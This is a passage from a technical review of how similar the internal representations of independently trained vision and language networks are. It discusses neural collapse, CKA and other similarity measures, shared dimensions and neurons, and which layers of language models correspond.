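When two networks have fully collapsed on the same balanced labels, the inner product of two training images' centred vectors in each network depends only on whether the images share a class. The two networks' tables of inner products are therefore identical up to scale, so linear CKA is exactly 1. The Procrustes score is also perfect, because a rotation or reflection can map any simplex onto any other of the same size, however their corners are paired.

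We can see how little the images matter by working out CKA for some imaginary comparisons. Each assumes full collapse on 50,000 training images in equal classes:

| Comparison | CKA in the last hidden layer |
|---|---|
| Same photographs, same ten labels | 1 |
| Photographs in one network and digits in the other, paired class by class | 1 |
| Same photographs, same random labels | 1 |
| Same photographs, ten labels in one network and five merged pairs in the other | 0.67 |
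| Same photographs, a separate set of ten random labels for each network | About 0.0002 |

The value of 0.67 follows from counting directions. A collapsed network with ten classes varies equally along nine directions, and a network with five classes varies equally along four. If the five classes come from merging the ten in pairs, the four directions lie within the space spanned by the nine, so CKA is 4 / (√9 × √4) = 2/3. If two ten-class networks are trained on separate random labels, their sets of nine directions are unrelated among 49,999 possible ones, so CKA is almost 0. Changing only the images leaves it at 1.

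Mutual k-NN, which measures how many of an image's nearest neighbours two networks share, can be near zero even when CKA is close to 1. Within a collapsed class of 5,000 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours depend on the tiny variation that remains. If that variation is unrelated in the two networks, mutual k-NN is only about 10/4,999, or 0.002.

Collapse also can't explain every kind of agreement near the output. In Mehrer and colleagues' networks, the distances between the ten category averages correlated strongly across seeds. In a perfect simplex all 45 distances are equal, so there would be no variation to correlate. The correlation must therefore come from departures from the simplex, where some classes lie closer together than others. Shared departures are better evidence of shared concepts than a high CKA between two collapsed layers.

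### Random labels

If collapse depends only on labels, a network that memorises random labels should collapse too. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) reports that a random-label experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports this prediction. *Feature Collapse* (2023) describes neural collapse as mostly independent of the task, unlike the local features a network learns from particular data. Two networks that memorise the same random labels would therefore agree on how to group images, even when the images in each group have nothing in common except their label.

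However, collapse does not explain all the similarity between late layers. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random labels. The early layers were equally similar across seeds in both groups. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were substantially more similar to each other than the networks trained on random labels were. The random-label networks were no more similar to each other than to a network trained on true labels.

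If networks collapsed fully on one shared set of labels, similarity should be high in both groups. This holds only for the last hidden layer and the training images, and not if each network gets its own random labels. The result suggests that true labels produce extra similarity because they follow real regularities in the images, which different networks can find and use in similar ways. It also helps interpret the rapid early convergence that Kapoor and colleagues observed. Images and architecture may be enough to make early layers similar, but similarity in later layers depends on labels that fit the images.

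### Coarse and fine labels

Yang and colleagues tested whether training on labels erases all other information. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs with little regard for meaning, pairing aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on only the merged labels. The network collapsed by the usual measures, and its vectors formed five clusters arranged in a simplex.

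Each cluster nevertheless contained two smaller ones, which matched the original classes and were still visible after 1,000 epochs. The team split each cluster in two with an unsupervised method, treated the ten resulting groups as new labels and trained a linear classifier on the network's vectors to predict them. It assigned over 93% of the test images to the correct original class, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten original labels. The team did not use the original labels to find the smaller clusters, but they had to know that each larger cluster contained two classes. They also matched the new labels to the original names in whichever way gave the highest accuracy.

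The order in which the vectors grouped during training also shows that images and labels have separate effects. The vectors grouped first by the original ten classes and only later by the five merged ones. When the team instead split every class at random to make 20 labels, the vectors again moved towards ten clusters first, and traces of that grouping remained at the end.

How much structure survives depends on how different the merged classes look. CIFAR-100 comes with 20 official groups of five related classes. In a network trained on these groups, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When the groups were chosen at random, the classes within them were much better separated. The substructure in the merged CIFAR-10 classes also depended on the architecture, appearing in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG networks.

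This fine structure is the part of a collapsed layer that could show that two networks agree about the images. Linear CKA gives it almost no weight, because nearly all the variance lies between the labelled classes. A fairer test would subtract the class means and then compare the two networks within each class.

### Why similarity need not rise at the end

Many depth profiles for classifiers don't rise sharply near the output, which suggests that collapse doesn't always force last layers to agree. One reason they don't is that researchers often compare networks on images that were not used for training.

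In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured the variation within classes relative to the variation between them, separately for training and test images. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, collapse occurred on the training images but not on the test images. Across their experiments, larger training sets produced more collapse on test images and less on training images.

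Hui and colleagues also explain why full collapse on unseen images is implausible. If every new image landed on the point for its correct class, a network trained on only ten images would contain a perfect classifier. A weaker version requires only that each new image land on one of the K points, right or wrong. This is possible in principle, but standard networks don't do it. Galanti and colleagues reported collapse on new samples, but Hui and colleagues do not count this as full collapse because the study does not show the variation vanishing for a training set of fixed size.

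The remaining variation within classes can lower measured similarity considerably. Suppose, in an invented example, that two networks with ten classes have class means that form perfect simplexes, but that on test images each network has as much variance within classes as between them. If the variance within classes is spread evenly over nine further directions that are unrelated in the two networks, CKA is 9 / (9 + 9) = 0.5, half its maximum, even though the class means agree completely.

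Hui and colleagues also found settings in which more collapse on the training images made the last layer's features worse for a new task. Similarly, Kornblith and colleagues found that losses which separate classes more strongly produce less transferable features.

### Collapse below the last layer

In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) looked for the same pattern at every depth. They used squared error to train a six-layer fully connected network, a VGG11 and a ResNet-18 on five image datasets, and measured collapse on the training images after each layer of interest.

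Some collapse appeared in most hidden layers, and it usually increased with depth. Its parts developed at different depths:

- Variation within classes fell steadily through the shallower layers, then levelled off.
- The angles between class means kept approaching the simplex value through the deeper layers.
- Agreement between the nearest-centre rule and the network's final decision also rose with depth, but levelled off later than the variation within classes did.

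Classes become separable in deeper layers when the task is harder. For handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers, the nearest class mean matched the network's decision in fairly shallow layers. For CIFAR-100, this happened only in the final layers, and the variation within classes did not fall significantly during training.

These results make similarity between two networks harder to interpret in earlier layers too, because on easy datasets the labels may account for much of it well before the output. The influence of the labels does not begin at any single depth, so leaving out the last layer is not enough to remove it. However, Parker and colleagues used only training images and left open whether the pattern holds on unseen ones.

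### Regression and language models

Training targets can also determine the late layers of networks that predict continuous quantities, which have no separate classes to form a simplex. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) studied networks that estimate a person's age from a photograph, predict the speed and steering angle of a simulated car, or imitate the movements of simulated robots. In the collapsed layers, which included several below the output, the activations lay almost entirely in a subspace with the same number of dimensions as the targets. Their arrangement in that subspace matched that of the targets, with a CKA close to 1. In a collapsed age estimator, for example, faces lie roughly along a line in order of age. The collapse required weight decay.

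Two such networks must resemble each other because both resemble the targets. CKA is the cosine of an angle, and the angle between the two networks is at most the sum of their angles to the targets. If each has a CKA of 0.95 with the targets, their CKA with each other is at least 0.80. As with classifiers, the networks would be this similar even if they used quite different evidence to predict the targets. But the spacing of the targets can reflect a real property of the images, such as age, whereas a simplex keeps only the division into classes.

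A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each possible next token. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists the conditions under which neural collapse usually appears, including equally common classes and training past zero error. Ordinary text meets neither condition, because some tokens are far more common than others and the same words can have several continuations, so no model can predict every next token correctly. Identical passages with different continuations also produce the same vector, which can't equal two different class means.

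A simplex of K points also needs K − 1 dimensions, but a language model may have a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens and vectors with only a few thousand entries. Neural collapse in a language model can therefore be only approximate, and the labels constrain its last layer less completely than they constrain an image classifier's.

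## What do the deep layers of different vision networks still share?

A similarity score for a whole layer combines many directions of activity, so it can be low even when two networks match closely on a few of them. In an invented example, if 50 of a layer's 512 directions match another network with a score of 0.9 and the other 462 score 0.05, the average is only 0.13. Kornblith and colleagues saw something like this in networks that differed only in random seed, which shared mainly their highest-variance directions. Later studies looked for shared directions in networks that also differ in architecture or objective.

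### Scoring one dimension at a time

In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) scored over 200,000 dimensions separately for universality. They reduced each channel to its maximum over the image, which discards position, and found the principal components of each layer. They then used linear regression to predict each component's values from the activations of another network. A component's universality is the median correlation between its predicted and actual values on held-out images, taken over all the other networks in the set. A score near 1 means that nearly all the other networks contain the component, and a score near 0 means that only one network has it.

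| Networks | What differed | Dimensions scored |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ResNet-18s | Random seed | 36,596 |
| 19 ImageNet classifiers | Architecture | 149,743 |
| 9 ResNet-50s | Training objective | 43,132 |
| 20 untrained ResNet-18s | Random seed | 9,413 |

The nine ResNet-50s had training objectives that included classification, contrastive learning, identifying how a picture had been rotated and solving jigsaw puzzles. In all three trained sets, most components scored near 0 and a small group scored near 1. The distribution was much the same whether the networks differed in architecture, objective or seed.

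These counts understate how much the networks share, because they weight every component equally, regardless of its variance. High-variance components usually scored higher, so the universal components account for a larger share of a layer's activity than of its dimensions. However, some of the ten largest components in a layer scored poorly.

The distribution also changed little with depth, and highly universal components appeared even in the deepest layers tested. This does not necessarily contradict the decline that Kapoor and colleagues measured, because they compared one layer with one other layer, while Chen and Bonner's regression could draw on all the sampled layers of the other network at once. A deep component might therefore have its match in a shallow layer. Chen and Bonner's result shows that deep layers contain widely shared dimensions, but not that those dimensions appear at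 the same depth in every network.

### What the shared dimensions represent

The most universal components in deep layers seem to reflect what an image shows, not just simple properties such as brightness. Chen and Bonner took the 100 most universal components from the last layer before the output in the nine ResNet-50s and used them to place images on a two-dimensional map. People, sports, animals and food formed visible clusters. Across 73,000 images, the team then compared distances on the map with distances between numerical summaries of the images' captions. The correlation was 0.35 for the most universal components and 0.00 for the least universal. In untrained networks, the most universal components mainly followed coarse gradients of light, and the correlation was 0.03.

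A correlation of 0.35 leaves most of the differences in caption meaning unexplained, but the contrast with the other two groups is clear. All nine networks were trained on ImageNet, so they might share these dimensions only because they saw the same images. A preliminary test on four networks trained on different image collections, including faces and places, also found strongly shared dimensions.

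The universal dimensions were also the ones that human brain activity predicted best. Eight people had viewed the same 872 photographs during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Chen and Bonner correlated the distances between images in each network's best-matching layer with the distances in visual cortex. When they kept only a network's ten, or even five, most universal dimensions, the correlation did not fall, and in the trained networks it rose slightly. The other dimensions therefore add almost nothing to the correlation. Human vision may still use more dimensions than that, because fMRI is coarse and noisy and could miss finer distinctions.

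### Comparing weights instead of activations

Two networks could have similar activations but compute them differently. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard therefore compare the weights of slightly simplified VGG-11 networks, which are classifiers with eight convolutional layers.

A convolutional layer has a k × k grid of weights for each pair of input and output channels. Guth and Ménard treated each grid as a data point and computed the eigenvectors of the grids' covariance, which are the spatial patterns that make up the filters. From the second layer on, the leading patterns were nearly the same at every depth. They also hardly changed across filter sizes and datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), or when random labels replaced the true ones. Layers differed mainly in how strongly they used each pattern. This fits Babaiee and colleagues' finding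 that a network can reuse its earliest depthwise filters throughout.

If the spatial patterns are always the same, a network can start with them and learn only how to combine channels. Guth and Ménard built such a network by splitting each layer into a depthwise and a pointwise step, with a ReLU between them. The depthwise step uses ten fixed filters (the five leading spatial patterns and their negatives), so the network learns only the pointwise weights that mix the channels.

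This version kept most of the original accuracy. Two trained networks now differ only in their mixing weights, but comparing these weights directly is meaningless because each network's channels have their own arbitrary axes. So Guth and Ménard first find the rotation A that best maps one network's activations φ onto the other's, φ′ ≈ Aφ. A neuron with weights w in the first network then corresponds to one with weights Aw in the second, because rotating both the weights and the activations leaves the weighted sum unchanged.

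For example, let A be a quarter turn, which sends (a, b) to (−b, a). A neuron with weights (3, 1) and input (2, 5) computes 6 + 5 = 11. In the second network, the weights become (−1, 3) and the input becomes (−5, 2), so the sum is again 5 + 6 = 11.

After this alignment, the leading eigenvectors of the mixing weights were similar across datasets well beyond the first few layers, even when the networks had trained on separate sets of ImageNet classes. The similarity gradually disappeared in the deepest layers. This supports the idea that networks specialise mainly through how they mix channels, which Babaiee and colleagues' experiments had not confirmed.

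The evidence comes only from VGG-type classifiers, and the comparisons of mixing weights used only images 32 pixels wide. Guth and Ménard did not test whether ResNets, transformers or self-supervised networks share their channel mixing. The alignment step assumes that the two networks' activations differ by little more than a rotation. If that assumption fails in deep layers, the weights there will look less similar than they are.

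Random labels affected the mixing weights far more than the spatial patterns. On a scale where 0 is the similarity expected after a random rotation and 1 is the highest expected, a network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels scored only about 0.2. Yet two networks trained on different random labels were highly similar up to the fifth layer. An earlier study of activations had found no such extra similarity among random-label networks in later layers. The results may differ because Guth and Ménard trained their networks on shifted and mirrored copies of the images, so all the networks had to learn to ignore those changes.

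### Single neurons that match

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) searched eight vision models for individual neurons or channels with the same role. Three of the models generate images, and the other five include a classifier, self-supervised networks and an image–text model. They generated 1,600 images with one model and passed them through another. They then correlated every unit in the first model with every unit in the second, across all images and positions, and kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five best matches.

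About 50 concepts typically emerged for a given set of models and images. For pictures of people holding a fish called a tench, the concepts included heads, hands, shirts and the fish, as well as contours, shading and skin tone. The team named the concepts by eye, and some matches may be misleading. In one example, units in two models responded where a dog's tongue would normally be, although no tongue was visible.

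The 2023 study searched all layers together and did not report which layers the matches came from. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) reported this for larger models. It used a stricter rule, counting two neurons as a match only if each was the other's single best match. Matches between image generators and OpenCLIP, a family of image–text models, occurred at many depths. In one OpenCLIP model they were concentrated in early layers, but the distribution across layers differed across model sizes.

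The number of matches grew with model size, roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, ten times as many neurons give about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by 60%. The matched neurons also became more selective. GPT-5.4, a language model that can read images, classified each neuron by whether the pictures that most activated it had a single feature in common. In larger models, a larger share of the matched neurons and a smaller share of the rest met this criterion.

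Untrained networks produced few matches and showed no such growth. The pattern was also absent in one trained family, DINOv3, possibly because its training places extra constraints on the intermediate layers.

Dravid and colleagues explain the growth with a model of limited capacity. Suppose that every network needs the same features, ranked r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the importance of a feature falls as 1/r^β. A feature's isolation s compares its contribution to the activity of its best neuron with everything else mixed into that neuron. The network has a total budget of isolation proportional to its number of neurons N, and each further increase in a feature's isolation is worth less than the last. The best allocation is

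s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r below r₀, and 0 beyond it,

where r₀ depends on the budget. For β = 2 and a budget of exactly N, r₀ = 1 + √N. With 10,000 neurons, r₀ is 101 and the first 50 features have an isolation of at least 3. In the model, two neurons with an isolation of 3 for the same feature correlate at 0.75, which is high enough to make a match likely. With a million neurons, the number of such features rises to 500, so a hundredfold increase in neurons gives only ten times as many. The remaining features share neurons, in mixtures that differ from network to network.

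### Do hard tasks leave few solutions?

The capacity model assumes that all networks need the same features but doesn't explain why. One explanation is the contravariance principle, the idea that hard tasks have few good solutions. Cao and Yamins set it out informally in 2024, and *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns it into theorems about pairs of networks that solve the same task.

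Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant shift turns one network's activations into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their individual neurons also match, apart from order and scale. The measure of difficulty is m, the smallest number of neurons in a layer that a network of a given design must use non-linearly to reach a given loss. A ReLU neuron counts toward m only if its input is positive for some data and negative for other data, and the next layer uses its output.

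The first theorem concerns two networks that are weakly aligned at two consecutive layers. If the earlier layer has d neurons and the task requires m of them, at least m/d of the layer's neurons must match individually. For example, if the layer has 512 neurons and the task requires 384, at least 75% must match.

The proof uses the bend that ReLU creates where a neuron's input crosses zero. The function ReLU(x − 1) is flat up to x = 1 and then rises. Multiplying the function by a constant or adding a constant to it doesn't move the bend, so these changes can't turn it into ReLU(x − 2), which bends at x = 2. If the next layers of two networks are weakly aligned, their bends must be in the same places, which requires matching neurons.

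The other main theorem assumes weak alignment only at the output end. If the layers are also minimal, meaning roughly that no neuron duplicates the work of others, then neurons must match in the earlier layers too, except for a set of weight values so small that randomly drawn weights would almost never fall in it. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering because agreement at the output forces agreement one layer at a time back towards the input.

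### What the theory predicts about depth

Real networks never agree exactly, so the theory also has an approximate version. The share of neurons that match to within a required accuracy θ is at least

1 − e² · (L₁L₂…Lₖ)² / ((1 − θ)² · d)

at a layer k steps before the output end. Here e is the mismatch at the output end, d is the width of the layer, and each L limits how much a mismatch can grow when traced back by one layer. Take e = 0.1, d = 100, θ = 0.9 and every L equal to 2. The theorem then guarantees that 96% of neurons match one layer back, 84% two layers back and 36% three layers back, but it guarantees nothing beyond that. (These values are invented.)

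When the L values exceed 1, as they do here, the guarantee is strongest near the output, but networks trained from different seeds are usually most similar near the input. Both can be true because the theorem gives only a minimum, and early layers may be similar for other reasons, such as the statistics of photographs. The theory therefore does not explain why similarity declines with depth.

For transformers, the theory predicts more specifically that the neurons inside each block should match across networks, but the individual axes of the running total that skip connections carry from block to block need not. Yamins and Nayebi argue that Kapoor and colleagues found no special role for individual axes in vision transformers because that team examined the class token in the running total. The matches that Dravid and colleagues found in transformers were all between neurons inside the blocks,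 as the theory predicts.

It is uncertain whether real networks are close to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi expect m to be a moderate or large share of a layer's width, but they have not measured it. Nguyen and colleagues deleted some layers of very large networks with little loss of accuracy, which suggests those networks were far from minimal.

The theorems also apply only to networks trained on the same task, so they can't directly explain dimensions shared by a classifier and a network that solves jigsaw puzzles. Chen and Bonner suggest two other explanations. Deep layers might encode natural images efficiently, as edge filters do in the first layer, or they might recover the objects, materials and lighting that produced them.

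### Similarity that appears before the solution

Kapoor and colleagues found that most similarity appears in the first epoch, which counts against contravariance. Yamins and Nayebi leave the role of learning dynamics to future work, but their theory allows a partial reply because it defines the number m for any level of loss, not just the lowest. If a network already needs most of its neurons to reach the loss typical after one epoch, the task could force strong similarity by then. Researchers could test this by training a network for one epoch and checking how many neurons they can remove before its loss rises.

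During training, Kapoor and colleagues also tracked only the Procrustes score, which ignores the directions of individual neurons. The theory predicts that neurons eventually match if two networks keep moving towards weak alignment, so single-neuron similarity could continue to rise after the Procrustes score levels off. The theory is harder to reconcile with the last layer of Mehrer and colleagues' networks, where similarity fell after the first epoch while accuracy rose.

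There is also evidence against the rival explanation, that the similarity comes mostly from the images and architecture. Guth and Ménard compared fully trained networks that had the same architecture and training images, but some had trained on true labels and others on random labels. The two groups had learned largely different ways of mixing channels, though they may still have been similar earlier in training, after one epoch.

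## At what depth do language models agree most?

Researchers often report that independently trained language models are most similar in their middle layers, but the evidence is mixed, partly because the studies measure two different things.

Comparing the layers of two models involves both correspondence, meaning which layer of model B best matches a given layer of model A, and strength, meaning how similar those two layers are. Suppose, using invented values, that every best match lies at the same relative depth, and that the matches for early, middle and late layers have similarity scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 in one pair of models and 0.3, 0.7 and 0.3 in another. The layers correspond equally well in both pairs, but only the second pair agrees most in the middle.

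### A phase of high intrinsic dimension

The main evidence that agreement peaks in the middle layers comes from *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024). The team compared OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, each with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token. The inputs were extracts of 20 words and punctuation marks from novels, Wikipedia and the Pile, a mixed collection of text. The team used the last token's vector because only that token can draw on the whole extract.

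They first measured each layer's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally. A coiled string has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even in a three-dimensional room, because distance along the string is enough to locate any point on it. Distances between neighbours give a way to estimate this number. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as rᵈ. If rₖ is the distance to a point's k-th nearest neighbour, then

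r₂ₖ / rₖ ≈ 2^(1/d), so d ≈ log 2 / log(r₂ₖ / rₖ).

A ratio of 2 gives one dimension, 1.41 gives two and 1.07 gives about ten. Cheng and colleagues fitted a statistical version of this relation and found intrinsic dimensions on the order of ten, far below 4,096.

The intrinsic dimension peaked partway through every model. In four of the five, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, or relative depths of about 0.2 to 0.6. In OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23, or 0.5 to 0.7. The peak did not appear in untrained models, and shuffling the words shrank it greatly, so it depends on how a trained model processes meaningful text. Most models also had a smaller second peak near the end, and OLMo's second peak was as high as its first.

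To compare models, the team used a measure called information imbalance. For each text, they found its nearest neighbour in layer A and then that neighbour's rank in layer B, where rank 1 is the closest. For N texts,

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × (average rank in B).

Δ is near 0 if the nearest neighbours in A are also very close in B. It is about 1 if the layers are unrelated, because a randomly chosen text has an average rank of about N/2. Δ also depends on direction, since A can predict the neighbours in B better than B predicts those in A.

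The region where two models' high-dimensional phases met always contained a concentration of layer pairs with a Δ of 0.1 or less. Because OPT's phase begins about ten layers later than the others', the matching layers need not be at the same relative depth. The peak layers of Pythia and OPT, the models with the highest intrinsic dimensions, predicted neighbours in the other models better than the other models predicted theirs.

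Low values of Δ also occurred outside the peaks. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest that high intrinsic dimension may be sufficient for similarity between models but not necessary. Their charts leave out every layer pair with Δ above 0.1, so they do not show how far similarity falls in those pairs.

It is also unclear how close a match the threshold represents. With the 10,000 texts used in each comparison, a Δ of 0.1 means an average rank of 500. That could happen if nine texts in ten kept the same nearest neighbour and the tenth text's neighbour had a random rank, or if every neighbour fell to about 500th place. Mutual k-NN with k = 1 would score about 0.9 in the first case and 0 in the second.

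This difference may help explain why the choice of measure mattered. CKA gave broadly the same picture as Δ, but the team found no interpretable pattern with neighbourhood overlap, which, like mutual k-NN, counts shared neighbours.

### Comparing features instead of texts

Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to compare. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. For an activation vector x, a sparse autoencoder computes

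f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Df,

where f lists how active each feature is, and each column of D is the direction of one feature in the layer's space. Training keeps x̂ close to x while penalising the total activity in f. It applies the same principle as the sparse coding of image patches described earlier.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation (3, 4) by setting the first feature to 3 and the second to 4, for a total activity of 7. Setting only the third feature to 5 gives the same result with a total of 5, so the penalty favours the third feature.

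Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether features have the same arrangement in different models, so that if the directions for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are close together in one model, the matching directions are close together in another. They paired each feature with the feature in the other model whose activity correlated with it most strongly over the same tokens. They then compared the two sets of directions using SVCCA, a version of canonical correlation analysis that first discards low-variance directions.

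In pairs of Pythia models and in pairs of Gemma models, the middle layers were the most similar, the late layers somewhat less so, and the early layers much less so. One of the best matches was between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. Their SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. A second measure, which correlates the distances between features, gave only 0.195, though this was also far above its value for random pairings.

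These scores cover only about 10% to 30% of the feature pairs, those left after filtering. The team removed features that responded mainly to spaces, punctuation and similar tokens, and pairs whose most activating tokens had no keyword in common. They also removed cases where several features had the same partner. The two models in each comparison had the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and mostly came from the same family.

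Two layers can have matching features and still score low. Lan and colleagues found that a set of feature pairs could have an average activity correlation of 0.6 but an SVCCA of only 0.03. In such a case, the paired features respond to many of the same tokens, but their directions are arranged differently. The low scores in early layers may therefore reflect differences in how features are arranged more than in which features exist.

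### Layers match along the whole network

In Wolfram and Schein's ice-climbing example, layer 30 of Llama's 32 layers matches layer 40 of Gemma's 42, and these are at almost the same relative depth (0.94 and 0.95). Layer 10 of Llama also matches layer 20 of Gemma, but their relative depths are 0.31 and 0.48. Even in this example, relative depth is only an approximate guide to which layers match.

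The full study covered 24 models from five companies, and the models ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each pair of models, Wolfram and Schein computed mutual k-NN between every layer of one and every layer of the other, using 2,048 web texts and k = 10. The similarity matrices had a diagonal ridge, and the ridge remained when they repeated the Llama and Gemma comparison with k = 1.

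They also tested whether the ridge could be a side effect of neighbouring layers resembling each other. They cut each matrix into blocks of neighbouring cells and shuffled the blocks, which preserved the local resemblance but destroyed any long diagonal. In every pair of models, the real matrix had a stronger diagonal than expected by chance (p ≤ 0.0154).

Some parts of the sequence take up more layers in one model than in another. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and Mistral-7B has 32. Their early layers matched almost one to one, but many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to a few in the smaller one. The late layers all resembled one another, so the ridge was less distinct there.

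Layers can correspond even between models with different architectures. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size, which has no attention and instead updates a running summary of the text with each token. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. A feature in layer l of Pythia's 12 usually had its best match around layer 2l of Mamba's 24.

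| Comparison with Pythia-160M | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia with a retrained autoencoder | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture instead of the seed lowered the average by only 0.02. Retraining the autoencoder alone also prevents a perfect match (last row), so some of the difference between models may come from the tool used to compare them.

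The features that matched best were mostly simple. Those with a correlation near 1 usually responded to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or part of a word. Features for more complex themes often had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because the two models could respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it. Wang and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to rate how complex each feature was, and the ratings supported this pattern.

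Individual neurons match far less often than sparse autoencoder features do. Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity between the neurons of Pythia and Mamba. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) found that only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal across transformers trained from different seeds. These neurons tended to appear at nearby layers in different models, which fits the same pattern of correspondence. Yamins and Nayebi's theory predicts matches inside the transformer's blocks, where these neurons lie, but it would predict a larger share of universal neurons if the models needed most of their neurons.

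### How strength varies with depth

These results show which layers match, but most don't show at what depth the match is closest. Wolfram and Schein measured how similar each layer was to its best match in another model. On web text, this similarity was about the same for early, middle and late layers.

Kapoor and colleagues compared copies of Pythia-160m trained from different seeds, using sentences from a benchmark of sentence meaning. Similarity was high across the layers, again with no sharp peak in the middle. Regression scored almost the same as Procrustes, as in vision networks. Layers at similar depths matched best, both between seeds and between Pythia-160m and the smaller Pythia-70m.

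They also tracked the first, middle and last layers through 154 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Here too, most of the similarity appeared well before the models reached their best performance. Procrustes similarity peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens, or about 3% of training, then levelled off or fell slightly, while the models' predictions continued to improve up to 300 billion tokens.

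This timing complicates the link to intrinsic dimension. Cheng and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension in a larger Pythia model grew over training and reached its final profile only at the last checkpoint. If higher intrinsic dimension were enough to make models more similar, similarity between seeds might be expected to keep growing too. The comparison is loose, though, because the two teams used different measures and models of different sizes.

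Older models showed a third pattern. According to Wolfram and Schein, *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) found that early layers were more similar across models than later ones. The models it compared included BERT, which Google trained in 2018 to fill in missing words. Some pairs of models, notably the base and large versions of BERT, still showed a diagonal ridge.

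The more recent studies differ in so many ways that their depth profiles are not directly comparable:

| Study | What it compares | Measure | Where similarity is strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Last token of short extracts | Rank of the nearest neighbour | In the high-dimensional phase, with some close matches outside it |
| Lan and colleagues | Selected features | Arrangement of feature directions | In the middle |
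| Wolfram and Schein | Last token of web texts | Share of ten nearest neighbours | About equal at every depth |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Sentences | Regression, Procrustes and permutation | No single depth reported, with high similarity across layers |

The results on ordinary text suggest that the middle layers of different language models are very similar, but not always more similar than the layers on either side, so the claim that models agree most in the middle is too general. The results are more consistent about which layers match. Matching layers tend to be at roughly similar depths, although OPT's late high-dimensional phase shows that the depths can differ.

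### Changing the text or the token

Even the weaker claim depends on the text. Wolfram and Schein gave the models 2,048 strings of 100 random letters, digits and punctuation marks. The early and late layers of different models still agreed, but the middle layers did not, and the diagonal ridge disappeared. The early and late layers mostly grouped strings by their last few characters, so the neighbours of a string ending in "Uc" also ended in "Uc". But when one model read English book extracts and the other read German translations, the middle layers were the most similar.

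The choice of token may matter too. In the earliest layers, the last token's vector mainly reflects that token, because little information from the rest of the text has been added to it. Two models could therefore agree on which texts are neighbours simply because those texts end in the same way. Averaging over all the tokens would give the ending less weight, but it would also include vectors from earlier tokens, which lack information about the text that follows them.

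Some indirect evidence suggests that the choice between using the last token and averaging over tokens affects where the important layers seem to lie. Cheng and colleagues associate the processing of meaning with a peak in intrinsic dimension, while earlier work by Valeriani and colleagues placed it in a valley between two peaks. The earlier work averaged over tokens and used a different kind of classifier to test for meaning, which Cheng and colleagues think may partly explain the disagreement. A direct test would run the same models on the same texts and compare the results from both methods.

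Further training can also change the profile. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with a version that Google had trained further to follow instructions. The two models were similar at every depth on web text, but their late layers were much less similar on prompts designed to test instruction following. Comparing models only on web text can therefore miss differences that appear on other inputs. This comparison does not measure agreement between independently trained models, because one model was made from the other.

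The models in all these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since put more effort into training models after the next-token prediction stage, including with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. If this later training also mainly changes late layers, newer models could differ more from one another near the output on the tasks it targets, while remaining similar on ordinary web text.

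## Why would the middle of a language model be the shared part?

The first and last layers of a language model depend closely on its vocabulary. The model starts by looking up one stored vector for each token. Every layer then adds something to that vector, and after the last layer the model compares the result with one stored vector for each possible next token. Near the input, the activations mostly reflect which token came in, and near the output they must point towards a particular next token. The layers in between are less tied to particular tokens. If they represent what a text means, their activations could be similar for two texts that have the same content but no words in common.

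### Stages of inference

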